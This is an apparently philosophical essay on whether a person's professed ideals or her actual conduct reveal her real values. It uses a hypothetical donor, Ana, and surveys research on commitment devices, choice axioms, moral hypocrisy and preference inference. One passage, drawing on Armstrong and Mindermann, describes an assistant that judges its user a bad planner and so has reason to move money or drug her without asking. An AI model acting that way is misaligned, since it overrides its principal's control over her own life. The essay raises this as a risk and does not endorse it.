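Scott Alexander reports this inference in a footnote to his post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* and rejects it. He sees no reason why the "mental balance of power" should differ between deciding whether to use stickK and deciding anything else. If the part of a man that wants to keep drinking controls what he does, it will also keep him from signing a contract to stop. We then learn nothing new about the part that wants to quit from his failure to sign.

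Alexander's reply fits the procrastinator who avoided anti-procrastination methods in case they worked. But commitment devices are supposed to work because the balance of desires is different when a choice is about the future. A smoker considering a contract about next month isn't holding a cigarette. In the Philippine survey, about 28% of clients were more patient about a choice six months away than about the same choice today, so distance sometimes favors patience. If a person's desire to change is still the weaker one at that distance, it is hard to say what evidence could show that he would change if he could.

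Caplan's inference has other weaknesses. Carrera and colleagues work through a simple model of a person who knows that she gives too little weight to the future, but also knows that on some days going to the gym won't be worth the trouble, because she is ill or has a deadline. If her bias is mild and at least one day in five is like that, she does better without a contract, however sincerely she wants to exercise more. Other people refuse a contract because they expect to manage without help. Nearly half of the smokers who turned down the contract predicted that they would quit within six months anyway.

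The phone experiment also suggests that sign-up rates depend heavily on effort and prompting. To use stickK, a person has to find the website, write a contract and usually risk money, whereas the phone limits were free and a survey led people to them. We would therefore expect the lack of interest in stickK if Caplan were right, but also if many people wanted to change but found the contracts costly, risky or a nuisance.

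### Changing one's character

The commitment studies concern habits, whereas Ana's pill would alter her generosity, which many people would count as part of her character. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities and traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were than traits like memory. Kindness and empathy were among the traits they least wanted to enhance.

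The reluctance depended partly on how the drug was described. Interest in changing the fundamental traits was higher when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling people to be who they were than when it presented the drug as making them more than they were. But the first wording comes close to assuming the revealing view. If Ana says yes to a pill after being told it will let out the generous person she already is, she may only be accepting that description. Her friend's question was more neutral because it mentioned only what the pill would make her do.

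*Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (Sun and Goodwin, 2020) left drugs aside and asked people how much they wanted to change each of their traits. They wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how people rated themselves on each trait, so most people's belief that they are already honest enough doesn't fully explain it. Friends and relatives who rated the same people showed a similar pattern, so it isn't just vanity.

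There is also some evidence that people who want to change their personalities can begin to do so. In *Volitional Personality Trait Change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) followed people for 16 weeks in each of two experiments. Those who initially wanted to increase a broad trait, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, tended to report increases in that trait and in related behaviour. An exercise designed to help them change did not work in the first experiment, but a revised version worked in the second. The results are self-reported, and someone who has decided to become more outgoing may describe herself that way before anyone else notices a difference.

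Together, these studies suggest that step 2 is more plausible for a wish to be calmer or more productive than for a wish to be kinder. This is awkward for the argument's defenders, who often use it to explain away moral failings. The finding doesn't refute the argument in Ana's case, since she isn't satisfied with her generosity, but it means she is less typical than the argument suggests. Many people who say they value generosity might turn the pill down, and the removal test would then provide no reason to exclude their reluctance to give from their values.

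### Ana's answer

The commitment studies were about people giving something up for their own later benefit, not about giving money away. The Philippine savers eventually got their pesos back, and the smokers who quit got their deposits back and probably better health. That is why economists can treat a lapse in these cases as impatience. Ana will never get her $10,000 back, and even if she were perfectly patient, she could still prefer her own holiday next year to a stranger's medicine next year. Evidence that people want to overcome their impatience is therefore of little relevance to her. The less encouraging evidence about kindness and compassion is closer to her case.

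We also can't apply an acceptance rate from one of these studies to the pill. The pill is free and certain to work, while the smoking contract cost money, which most signers lost. Some smokers who refused the contract would presumably have taken a pill that ended their craving. But the contract ended after six months, and participants could loosen their phone limits the next day. A pill that permanently changed what they wanted might have put many of them off. These differences would affect acceptance in opposite directions, and we can't learn from experiments with real devices which matters more to Ana.

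Her assistant could still learn something by borrowing a method from the gym study and asking the opposite question. Some weeks after her "yes", it could ask whether she would take the second pill, which would remove only her guilt. If she refused, her first answer would look less like politeness or a habit of agreeing. If she accepted, she might have answered carelessly both times, or she might just want the guilt to stop. The gym contracts didn't raise this problem, because going less often than intended isn't a way to relieve guilt.

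The assistant could also offer Ana a real plan for giving more, modeled on an American retirement plan called Save More Tomorrow. Ashraf and colleagues describe how workers in that plan agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises and may cancel at any time. Over 40 months, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their income to saving 13.6%. Ana could agree to give away part of her future pay rises in the same way. If her salary rose by $1,500 and half of the rise went to the poor, her yearly gift would go from $1,000 to $1,750, and she would still have more to spend than before.

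If Ana cancelled the plan before the first payment, her assistant would have reason to doubt her "yes" to the pill. If she let the plan run until it reached 20%, the assistant would have much better evidence than it has now. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because she might have forgotten about the plan. Giné and colleagues point out that such plans work partly because people tend to leave existing arrangements alone.

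## Are lapses from one's ideals like cognitive biases?

The argument from self-modification depends on treating like cases alike, so it works only if Ana's small gifts resemble the shopper's mistake about the coat in the respect that matters. She would remove both if she could. But people would also remove some things that plainly belong to their values, such as the widow's grief, so this resemblance isn't enough. We need to know what is wrong with a bias, and whether the same thing is wrong with giving 2%.

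### What makes a bias a mistake

In a clear case of bias, a person fails a standard that she already accepts and that doesn't depend on her desires. Suppose a shopper thinks a coat is cheap, but her assistant finds the same coat elsewhere for half the price. We can correct her without knowing what she wants. She was trying to judge whether the coat was cheap, so she gives up her belief and doesn't feel that she has lost anything.

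It is hard to find a standard of that kind that Ana fails. "I ought to give 20%" doesn't contradict "I give 2%", and no rule of probability fixes the size of a gift. She clearly fails her own ideal, which she accepts, but she may well accept another standard too. Suppose she also thinks that people may enjoy what they earn, and that a daughter should keep something back for her mother's old age. Then one of her own standards would favour keeping most of the $9,000, whereas nothing the shopper believes about shopping favours being wrong about the price.

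A supporter of the argument can reply that Ana has already ranked these standards, because she says that she ought to give 20% all things considered. If she means it, she may be failing a more formal standard. Rationality arguably requires people to do what they judge best, whatever that is, and akrasia violates this requirement. But Ana could meet the requirement either by giving $10,000 or by coming to think that 2% is enough, and it doesn't favour either option. The shopper can only correct her belief about the coat, because believing that the coat is cheap doesn't make it cheap.

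### Four causes of a 2% gift

Many explanations fit Ana's bank statement, but four matter most for the comparison with cognitive biases: misinformation, forgetting, present bias, and caring more about herself than about strangers.

Suppose first that Ana thinks charities spend most of their money on offices, when in fact nearly all of it reaches poor families. The comparison with bias fits this case well, and her assistant can test it by showing her the accounts. In the comments on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, one participant proposed a general version of this test, which is to find the part of an agent that predicts the world, replace its predictions with the truth, and see what the agent then tries to achieve. The same thread contains a warning that this works only as far as a person's beliefs and desires can be separated. Some people have built their whole identity on a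 delusion, and without it they might have few goals left. Ana's opinion of charities is presumably easier to separate from what she wants.

Forgetting is also like a bias. If Ana meant to raise her gift every January but forgot, she failed to carry out her own intention, and the failure would be the same if she had meant to buy a boat. A reminder would test whether forgetting explains the lapse. If she dismissed the reminder four years running, we would need another explanation.

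Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Some clients of a Philippine bank, for example, were more patient about a choice six months away than about the same choice today. Someone with this bias defeats her own plans, but she could remove the inconsistency by becoming either more patient on the day or less patient in advance. Most people would side with the advance plan, and in doing so they choose which standpoint to judge from. The comparison between lapses and cognitive biases therefore holds for present bias only if we have some reason to trust her judgment when she made the plan over her judgment on the day.

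Present bias also doesn't explain Ana's standing order well. Nearly all the payments were in the future when she set it up, so if impatience were her only problem, she should have found it easy to choose a higher amount. Present bias might still explain why she keeps putting off changing the order, which would take ten minutes.

Finally, suppose Ana knows the facts, remembers them, and would choose the same gift for next year as for today. She cares more about her holidays than about families she will never meet. Her lapse is then unlike a cognitive bias, because she has made no error that anyone could point out without appealing to morality. A moral philosopher might say she cares about the wrong things, but that criticizes her values without giving any reason to deny that they are hers.

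The shortfall may have several causes, and Ana's assistant could try to remove them one at a time. Suppose accurate accounts raise her gift from $1,000 to $2,000, a yearly reminder raises it to $3,000, and deciding a year ahead raises it to $5,000. The comparison with cognitive biases would then apply to at most $4,000 of the $9,000 shortfall. We can't learn any of this from her "yes" to the pill, because the pill would make her give the full 20% whatever the cause.

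### Changing the choice or dropping the rule

If people can resolve a conflict between a principle and a choice by changing either one, we could ask them which they would change. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" when he reversed one of his own preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people see such conflicts the same way.

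The study's 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six rules, which economists call axioms, for choosing between gambles. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are on offer. If a subject endorsed a rule, the experimenters might later use it to choose for her and pay her based on that choice. About 85% of subjects endorsed each rule. Only about 10% endorsed the opposite rules, which the researchers had included to detect people who would agree to anything.

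The subjects then chose between gambles that often lead people to break such rules. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Endorsing a rule had no visible effect on their choices, just as Ana's ideal has no visible effect on her giving.

Finally, each subject saw the rules she had endorsed beside the choices that broke them. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, left the conflict standing in 37%, and made some other change in 3%. When they restored consistency, they did it by changing their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards,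 though they caution against generalising.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed this result in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reanalysed the data so that subjects with many violations, and rules tested with many gambles, no longer dominated the average. People were then clearly readier to change their choices for a real rule than for its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a new online experiment on the second of these, with 451 participants, people who had endorsed and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. The effect is real but much smaller than in the original laboratory study. In the new experiment, 51% of participants also endorsed the opposite rule, so endorsing a rule may not mean very much.

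The other four rules are harder to interpret. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject some of them, or may not recognise a violation when the rule is complicated. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also suggests that people may keep their violations intentionally, and remarks that experiments of this type all involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study gives this remark some support. It tested the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers A to B should still do so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. When their choices conflicted with this rule, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If people changed their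 choices because they saw the matter more clearly, we would expect the better reasoners to do so more often.

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study attitudes to fairness, but they didn't test any moral ideals. There are reasons to expect a different result for those. Their gambles paid between $0 and $30, so a subject gave up very little by following a rule, whereas following her ideal would cost Ana $9,000 a year more than her conduct does. Ana's ideal is also about what to want, while the axioms only require people to be consistent in what they want.

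The design would still improve on the pill question. Ana's assistant could show her the stated 20% beside her bank statement and invite her to change the gift, the figure, both or neither, whereas her friend asked only about changing the gift. If Ana replied that 5% was closer to what she really believed, the assistant would learn something that no question about pills would have revealed. She might also leave the conflict unresolved, as the subjects did more than a third of the time.

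### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the practice of inferring what people prefer by correcting for their errors. They argue that behavioural economists who give advice about welfare implicitly picture each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them before the person acts on them, and the economist tries to reconstruct them. Infante and his colleagues think psychology gives no good reason to believe in such an agent.

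Their argument is clearest in the case of a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. He may have made no mistake in reasoning on either day, although the usual diagnosis is that at least one of the choices is an error. He may just have felt more like eating what he saw first. Even with perfect information, attention and logic, he might still feel that way, and then there would be no hidden preference between cake and fruit for us to recover.

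On the revealing view, there is likewise an inner Ana who gives 20% and would emerge if her reluctance went away. The pill would certainly make Ana into someone who gives 20%, but that wouldn't show that this inner Ana existed before she took it.

This objection is weak when the error is a factual mistake. We don't need to believe in an inner rational Fred to say that he wants the box with the diamond in it, since he would tell us so himself once he looked inside. The objection is stronger when the supposed error is inconsistency.

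One can defend behavioural economics without assuming an inner agent. Nielsen and Rehbeck let subjects judge their own choices instead of reconstructing their hidden preferences, and take no position on where the mistakes come from. Infante and his colleagues could answer that a revised choice may express a new preference, which the subject formed when she saw the rule and her choice side by side. Nielsen and Rehbeck allow for something close to this when they say that some people may like their choices to be consistent. If that is what happens, it supports the creating view more than the revealing one.

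Ana has been stating her ideal for years, so someone defending the revealing view might also say that it isn't hidden. But she has also been giving 2% for years, and the defender still needs a reason to think that the ideal, rather than the conduct, reflects her true values. It would be circular to reply that the conduct is a kind of bias.

### Preferences or constraints

In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), the economist Matthew Rabin describes two kinds of moral motivation that can produce the same conduct. One person weighs the harm she may do against her own enjoyment, as she would weigh any two things she cared about. The other pursues her own enjoyment and treats morality as a limit on how she may do so. Rabin's main example is a shopper who is unsure whether the farmers who grow her grapes exploit their workers, but he notes that a person can also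 be unsure whether she has an obligation at all.

Let v be the enjoyment Ana would get from keeping the $9,000, on a scale where doing wrong counts as a loss of 1, and let q be the probability that keeping it is wrong. If she has moral preferences, keeping the money is worth v − q to her, so she keeps it whenever q is no greater than v. If she has a moral constraint, keeping it is worth the full v as long as q is no greater than some threshold y, and above that threshold she gives the money away. When y equals v, both versions of Ana act the same at every fixed value of q, so nobody could distinguish them by watching what they give.

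The two Anas behave differently when they can find out more. If v and y are both 0.3 and q is 0.2, both Anas keep the money. Suppose Ana's assistant then offers a free report that would settle whether keeping it is wrong. There is a 0.8 chance the report shows that keeping the money isn't wrong, in which case she gets 0.3. Otherwise she gives the money away and gets 0. Her expected payoff from reading the report is therefore 0.24. The Ana with moral preferences expects 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 if she doesn't read it, so she reads it. The Ana with a constraint expects 0.3 if she doesn't read it, so she leaves it unopened.

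This makes the case of misinformation less simple than it looked. If Ana thinks badly of charities because she has taken care not to find out about them, her false belief depends on her desires in a way that the shopper's does not. It also matters to the larger comparison. For an Ana with a constraint, keeping the money is what she is after and the ideal is in her way, so it would be odd to call her conduct a distortion of a wish to give. Rabin describes self-interest as such a person's "real goal", though that is part of his model and not something he discovered about people. A devout man may find his religion's rules burdensome and still think that they are more truly his than the appetites they restrain. (Whether an ideal like Ana's might serve mainly to impress other people is a separate question.)

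### Bad planning or different values

With Rabin's two agents, an observer can at least learn something by offering a report. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that in general no amount of watching will separate what someone values from how badly she pursues it. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases as well as her skill. Her policy π is everything she would do in every situation, and the two parts must together produce it:

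p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows Ana's behaviour, π, perfectly. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from it, because we can let p be the planner that produces π no matter what reward function we give it. So even complete knowledge of Ana's behaviour is compatible with her valuing anything at all.

That planner is absurd, but the same difficulty arises with sensible ones. Suppose Ana divides her $50,000 between herself and the poor, and the value of each part to her rises with its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. She gives the poor a weight of w and herself a weight of 1 − w. Her planner, however, may count the poor at only a fraction k of their proper weight. The share of her income that she gives is then:

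share = kw / (1 − w + kw)

If w is 0.02 and k is 1, Ana plans perfectly and gives 2%. If w is 0.20 and k is about 0.082, she cares ten times as much about the poor, but her planning gives them only about 8% of their weight, so she still gives 2%. If w is 0.01 and k is about 2.02, she again gives 2%, but she cares about the poor half as much as her gifts suggest, and guilt makes her give twice what she otherwise would.

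Watching Ana for longer wouldn't show which of the three she is. If her salary rose to $80,000, all three Anas would give $1,600. If her employer matched her donations dollar for dollar, they would all still give 2%, because doubling a gift adds the same amount to its logarithm, whatever the size of the gift.

The difference matters to her assistant. If w is 0.20, giving $1,000 instead of $10,000 is as bad, by her own values, as losing about 26% of her income and dividing the rest properly. If w is 0.02, giving $10,000 instead of $1,000 is as bad as losing about 14%.

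When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle isn't enough to infer a person's values from her behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Some of the shortest descriptions are useless. In one, Ana values nothing and behaves as she does anyway. In another, she values doing exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. In a third, she hates everything she does and her planning always picks the worst option by her own values. Each is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour alone. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible account also gives an account that isn't noticeably more complicated.

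Sensible accounts are probably longer, because they have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their case as a conjecture, and their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But simplicity clearly doesn't support the revealing view. The Ana who plans perfectly is easier to describe than the generous Ana with a faulty planner, because her description can leave out k.

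A commenter on the *Master-Slave Model* post had made the general point that "One agent's bias is another agent's heuristic." People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have got from observation alone. The removal test is an assumption of this kind. Ana's "yes" to the pill can't replace it, because answering questions is also behaviour. Perhaps w is 0.20 and her planner fails when she makes a transfer, or perhaps w is 0.02 and she just says generous things.

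Looking at how someone reaches a decision might help us tell what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand, calling a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. We could tell which motive she had by reading the calculation behind her call, provided we knew what its parts referred to, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

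Finding too many mistakes in a person's choices is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine which serves a person's reward function has a reason to take control away from her if it models her as a bad planner. The worse she plans, the more the machine could gain by replacing her decisions. Their model has no term for her interest in running her own life. If Ana's assistant decided that w was 0.20 and k was 0.08, it would have a reason to send the money without asking her, and perhaps to give her the pill without her knowledge.

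### Recovering values by assuming a bias

An observer can better infer a person's values by assuming what form their mistakes take. Allowing only for random errors isn't enough, because a smoker who wishes to quit lapses in the same direction every day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together.

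In their simulated town, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café. The program assumes that people multiply the value of a benefit delayed by d by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. It then works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience would make the observed routes likely. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. With only these three meals as evidence, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. When 120 people rated explanations for routes like Alice's and Beth's, they also gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it.

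The method depends on the list of biases we give it. We could add every departure from the standard axioms to the list, but the 2026 replication suggests that people reliably disown only some of them. A more capable system that learns from fewer examples still has this problem. The AI agent that learned a subject's preferences from 13 choices in the 2026 experiment must have relied on assumptions about what people are like, because 13 choices alone are compatible with any values.

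Assuming present bias would at least produce a prediction about Ana. Suppose her impatience is 1, with delays measured in months. Suppose also that she would enjoy spending the money at once, while the benefit to the poor arrives about 11 months after she gives. The benefit then counts at about 8% of its weight, which would lead the Ana with a weight of 0.20 to give 2%. If she instead decides today how much to give a year from now, both the spending and the benefit are delayed. The benefit then counts at about 54% of the weight of the spending, and she should choose to give nearly 12%, or $5,900. The Ana with a weight of 0.02 and no impatience should still choose 2%.

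If she chose $5,900, her assistant would have good evidence that impatience had been hiding some of her generosity. If she chose $1,000, it might conclude that she cares little about the poor. Or it might add another bias to its list, a tendency to give too little weight to people she can't see. A weight of 0.20 would then fit whatever she gave, so her choice wouldn't help the assistant work out how much she cares. A supporter of the revealing view will say that failing to picture distant people is a defect of imagination, much like misjudging a price, while a critic will say that finding it hard to keep strangers in mind is a large part of caring less about them.

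## Could the ideals be the distortion?

Both sides in that dispute accept that the 20% is Ana's own ideal, though they disagree about her small gifts. A more cynical critic would say that what people say is also biased, because they tend to describe themselves in ways that others will approve of. If that tendency produced Ana's 20%, her assistant should use what she gives to correct what she says, not the other way round.

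### Saying the right thing

Social desirability bias, as psychologists call it, leads people to over-report good behaviour and under-report bad behaviour in surveys. The economist Bryan Caplan cites this bias on Econlib (2014) to defend economists' distrust of mere words, and he had applied it to weakness of will in a post there in 2007.

His example there is a drunk who has lost his wife and children, and who sincerely prefers alcohol to them. If he calls himself a fool, he gets some pity. If he says he likes whiskey better than his family, people are horrified. He can keep drinking either way, so he calls himself a fool. On this account he isn't akratic, since he does what he prefers and only misdescribes his preference. Ana may be doing the same, since she gave up nothing by saying "yes" to the pill and would have sounded mean if she had said "no".

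The example shows that a man would make this confession even if he didn't mean it, but he would also make it if he did, so the confession is weak evidence. Caplan relies on the small demand for commitment websites to show that insincere talk about self-control is common, but that small demand has other explanations. One reader of another Econlib post (2014) objected that Weight Watchers had built a large international company on members who weigh themselves in front of one another.

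Caplan also treats more behavior as preference than most people would. According to commenters on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, he thinks a man who washes his hands compulsively must prefer to do it, because he would stop if someone held a gun to his head. One commenter answered that a man with a broken foot might climb the stairs at gunpoint too. Another, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, reported having to touch a red dish on every trip out the back door for fear that their mother would die. They found this unpleasant and knew the dish made no difference, so it would be odd to call the ritual one of their values. Ana's attachment to her money is different, because she enjoys what she buys with it.

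### The press secretary

Hanson's version of the cynical view doesn't require anyone to lie. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which puts together a coherent story in which high motives explain whatever the company does. The department has some influence on policy because it can warn the boss that a plan will look bad, but profits mostly drive the company's behaviour. In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson adds that people declare values different from their real priorities mainly to show which allies they support. If he is right, Ana announces 20% mainly to show her support for her friends, and she would announce a different ideal if she had different friends.

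Hanson's evidence is mostly a pattern in when people favour their ideals. *Toward Honest Ideals* lists 16 conditions under which he thinks they probably do so more, including when they are talking rather than acting, when the act demands little of them, when nobody is likely to check their words later, and when the people watching are numerous or important. He also quotes a study in which thoughts of romance made women more helpful in public but not in private. He argues that if people just had weak wills, their lapses should look random, but these look like a detailed plan for balancing a good image against the sacrifices it requires. Similarly, if a company keeps its environmental promises only where customers will notice, we call the promises a publicity strategy, even if the company's spokesman believes them.

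Much of the list is conjecture, and several of the conditions would also apply to sincere people. For example, someone who cares about both the poor and her holidays will give more readily when it costs her little. Only the conditions about an audience clearly support Hanson's view, so we would want to know whether Ana would give more if her colleagues could see her gifts.

Discussing his theory of conscious and unconscious motives in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, Alexander (2010) pointed out that a person who advertised good intentions but never acted on them would not convince anyone for long. This might explain why Ana gives $1,000 instead of nothing. It also means that even an ideal she holds for show must have some influence on what she does.

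### The coin and the mirror

If the cynics are right, people will go to some trouble to look fair but avoid the sacrifices that being fair requires. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson designed experiments to separate wanting to look fair from wanting to be fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each student decided whether to give herself a rewarding task or a dull one, and was told the other task would go to another participant, who didn't exist. When the experimenters didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the rewarding task.

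The researchers also gave 20 participants the option to flip a coin. Ten didn't flip, and nine of them took the better task. Nine of the ten who flipped also ended up with it. If all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have won the better task only about 1% of the time. About five should have lost, so about four must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. Across the series, 85–90% of those who flipped took the better task, and they rated their decision as more moral than did people who took it without flipping.

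*Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* describes three follow-up studies. In the first, clear labels on the coin prevented anyone from misreading the result, but the outcome was still unfair. In the second, some participants faced a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves. Those who flipped the coin in front of it took the better task exactly half the time and rated the morality of their decision 8.8 out of 9 on average.

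The mirror result has two possible explanations. The participants may have cared about fairness all along and needed only to notice what they were doing. Or the mirror may have made it harder for them to fool themselves, so that they could feel fair only by being fair. The third study supports the second explanation to some extent. When participants had not been prompted to think about moral standards before acting, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. Ana's assistant should keep in mind that if it shows her the 20% beside her bank statement, she might lower the figure because she has thought better of it, or because lowering it is the easiest way to feel consistent.

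Batson, Thompson and Chen tested two innocent explanations in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* and found no support for either. One was that people falsified the flip because social standards weren't on their minds, and the other was that honest winners accounted for the high moral ratings. Batson (2008) reviewed the series in *Moral masquerades* and reported little evidence that people aim to be moral and considerable evidence of hypocrisy.

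Other researchers have found similar behaviour with money. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three studies, with 256 participants, of a game in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. People's actions did not match what they said. They would let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew they were being hypocritical. But the abstract of a four-study version of the paper, with 320 participants, also reports that people who endorsed universalism (roughly, concern for everyone's welfare) were more likely to act with integrity, so some people's stated values do predict what they do.

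Two later papers do little to help us interpret Ana. In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, researchers ran an online version of the task and asked participants how good it would make them feel to be caring, fair and generous. Its subtitle describes moral identity as about "better appearances". *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) links hypocritical blame to less willingness to make an effort for others, but leaves open whether the hypocrites' moral intentions are deceptive or genuine.

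Batson's experiments are good evidence that many people want credit for fairness without the sacrifices it requires, but weaker evidence that they care only about the credit. The original groups were tiny, and avoiding a dull task is not much like keeping an ideal for years. Someone indifferent to fairness would also have little reason to deceive herself about being fair. The students may have cared about being fair, but less than they cared about avoiding boredom. Ana doesn't even pretend to give more than she does, and she admits that her 2% is too little.

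### Do the cynical and naive accounts disagree?

Alexander once found Caplan's view plausible, but came to think it meaningless. He asks which part of the mind is supposed to prefer the whiskey, since it doesn't seem to be the conscious part. When he wastes time on a website, he has never thought of it as fooling everyone into believing he'd rather be studying. He has tried ways to stop procrastinating without telling anyone. Dieters don't bring out the cupcakes as soon as they're alone, or if they do, they feel guilty.

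Alexander argues that if the drinker consciously believes he wants to stop, the cynical and naive accounts agree that his conscious mind determines what he says and his unconscious mind determines what he does. They differ only in which part counts as real and deserving of sympathy. On the naive account, he really wants to stop and the unconscious part hijacks his actions, whereas on the cynical account, he really wants to drink and the conscious part hijacks his thoughts.

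Which desires we label as true can have practical consequences. Alexander imagines a wealthy liberal who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling car. A petrol tax would help her do what she really wants if we side with her conscious mind, and would stop her from doing it if we side with her unconscious mind.

Alexander's argument works against Hanson's press secretary, who believes the official story, but less well against Caplan's drunk, who knows that he prefers alcohol. Whether someone is lying or self-deceived is a factual question, and we might answer it by watching what he does when alone. The money experiments suggest that at least some hypocrites aren't fooling themselves. But even if Ana is sincere and we know everything about how her ideal and her reluctance work, we still have to decide which to call real.

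The removal test has a serious problem. Only the part of Ana that talks can answer a question about a pill, so asking her lets that part judge for all of her. Her "yes" therefore can't show that her conscious mind is the real one, because the test already assumes it is.

If Hanson is right, Ana's unconscious mind benefits from both an ideal that impresses people and a reluctance that limits how much she gives. From that standpoint, she is better off with both, so under the opposite assumption the test would remove neither. An assistant that followed the test would help her keep professing an ideal of 20% while giving 2%.

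To apply the test, we first need another reason to side with the conscious mind. Alexander offers three: conscious minds are potentially rational, informed by morality, and capable of experience. The second is a moral reason to favour Ana's ideal, and someone could accept it without thinking the ideal is more truly hers. The third doesn't clearly favour the ideal, because Ana consciously enjoys the holidays the $9,000 pays for. Rationality may be the best of the three, but as we saw with the cognitive biases, reason alone doesn't settle how much she should care about strangers.

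### Wei Dai's master and slave

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, published by the computer engineer Wei Dai in 2009, describes a simple imaginary agent for testing proposals to extract people's preferences. The agent has two parts. The master represents the unconscious mind and values health, sex, status and power for their own sake. The slave represents the conscious mind and wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master makes it want.

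The master can't act, but it controls the slave by rewarding it with pleasure, punishing it with pain, and rewriting its values. It might make the slave obsessed with number theory as a way to gain status as a mathematician. When circumstances change, the slave may suddenly find abstract mathematics a waste of time and turn to politics and philanthropy. The slave doesn't know that the master made this change, or that it did so to gain status and power.

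Several familiar facts about people fit this model. The slave honestly says that it loves mathematics for its own sake, because it doesn't know the master's plans. It can sincerely seek power to help others, then lose interest in helping them once its power is secure. It wants pleasure, but it doesn't want a machine to stimulate its brain with constant pleasure. The master has given it an aversion to such a machine because a person attached to one would have little chance of gaining status.

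Wei Dai notes that the model ignores akrasia, so we have to adapt it slightly for Ana. Suppose her master gives her slave the ideal of giving 20%, because generous talk wins friends, but also makes every large transfer painful. The slave weighs the ideal against the pain and sends 2%. Wei Dai considers three answers to the question of what an AI should do to serve this agent.

1. The AI could treat the agent as a whole. The master's values then look like the real ones, and the slave is like a subroutine in a computer program, whose goals matter only as means. The AI would pursue Ana's health, sex life, status and power. It would send the $9,000 only if that were a good way to improve her position, and would probably prefer a smaller gift that people noticed.
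2. It could serve only the slave. It would then try to give Ana pleasure, spare her pain and satisfy the ideals she has now. It might send the $9,000 and find a way to stop the transfer from hurting.
3. It could treat the two as separate individuals and look for a compromise between them. For Ana this might mean a gift somewhere between 2% and 20%, though the model doesn't determine where.

In favour of the second answer, Wei Dai suggests that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and the slave is the conscious one. But the slave's values change, so the AI would devote itself to theorems if it read them during the mathematical phase and to philanthropy if it read them a year later. Wei Dai thinks this randomness seems wrong.

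One commenter asked what was wrong with a value having a random origin. People often fall in love with someone they met by chance, and they don't want their partner any less when they reflect on that. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help much if a powerful AI reads a person's values once and acts on them forever. Ana's household assistant can at least ask her again next year. Another commenter imagined a boy who loves sweets and video games and thinks that girls are icky. If an AI served only the slave, he might never grow out of it.

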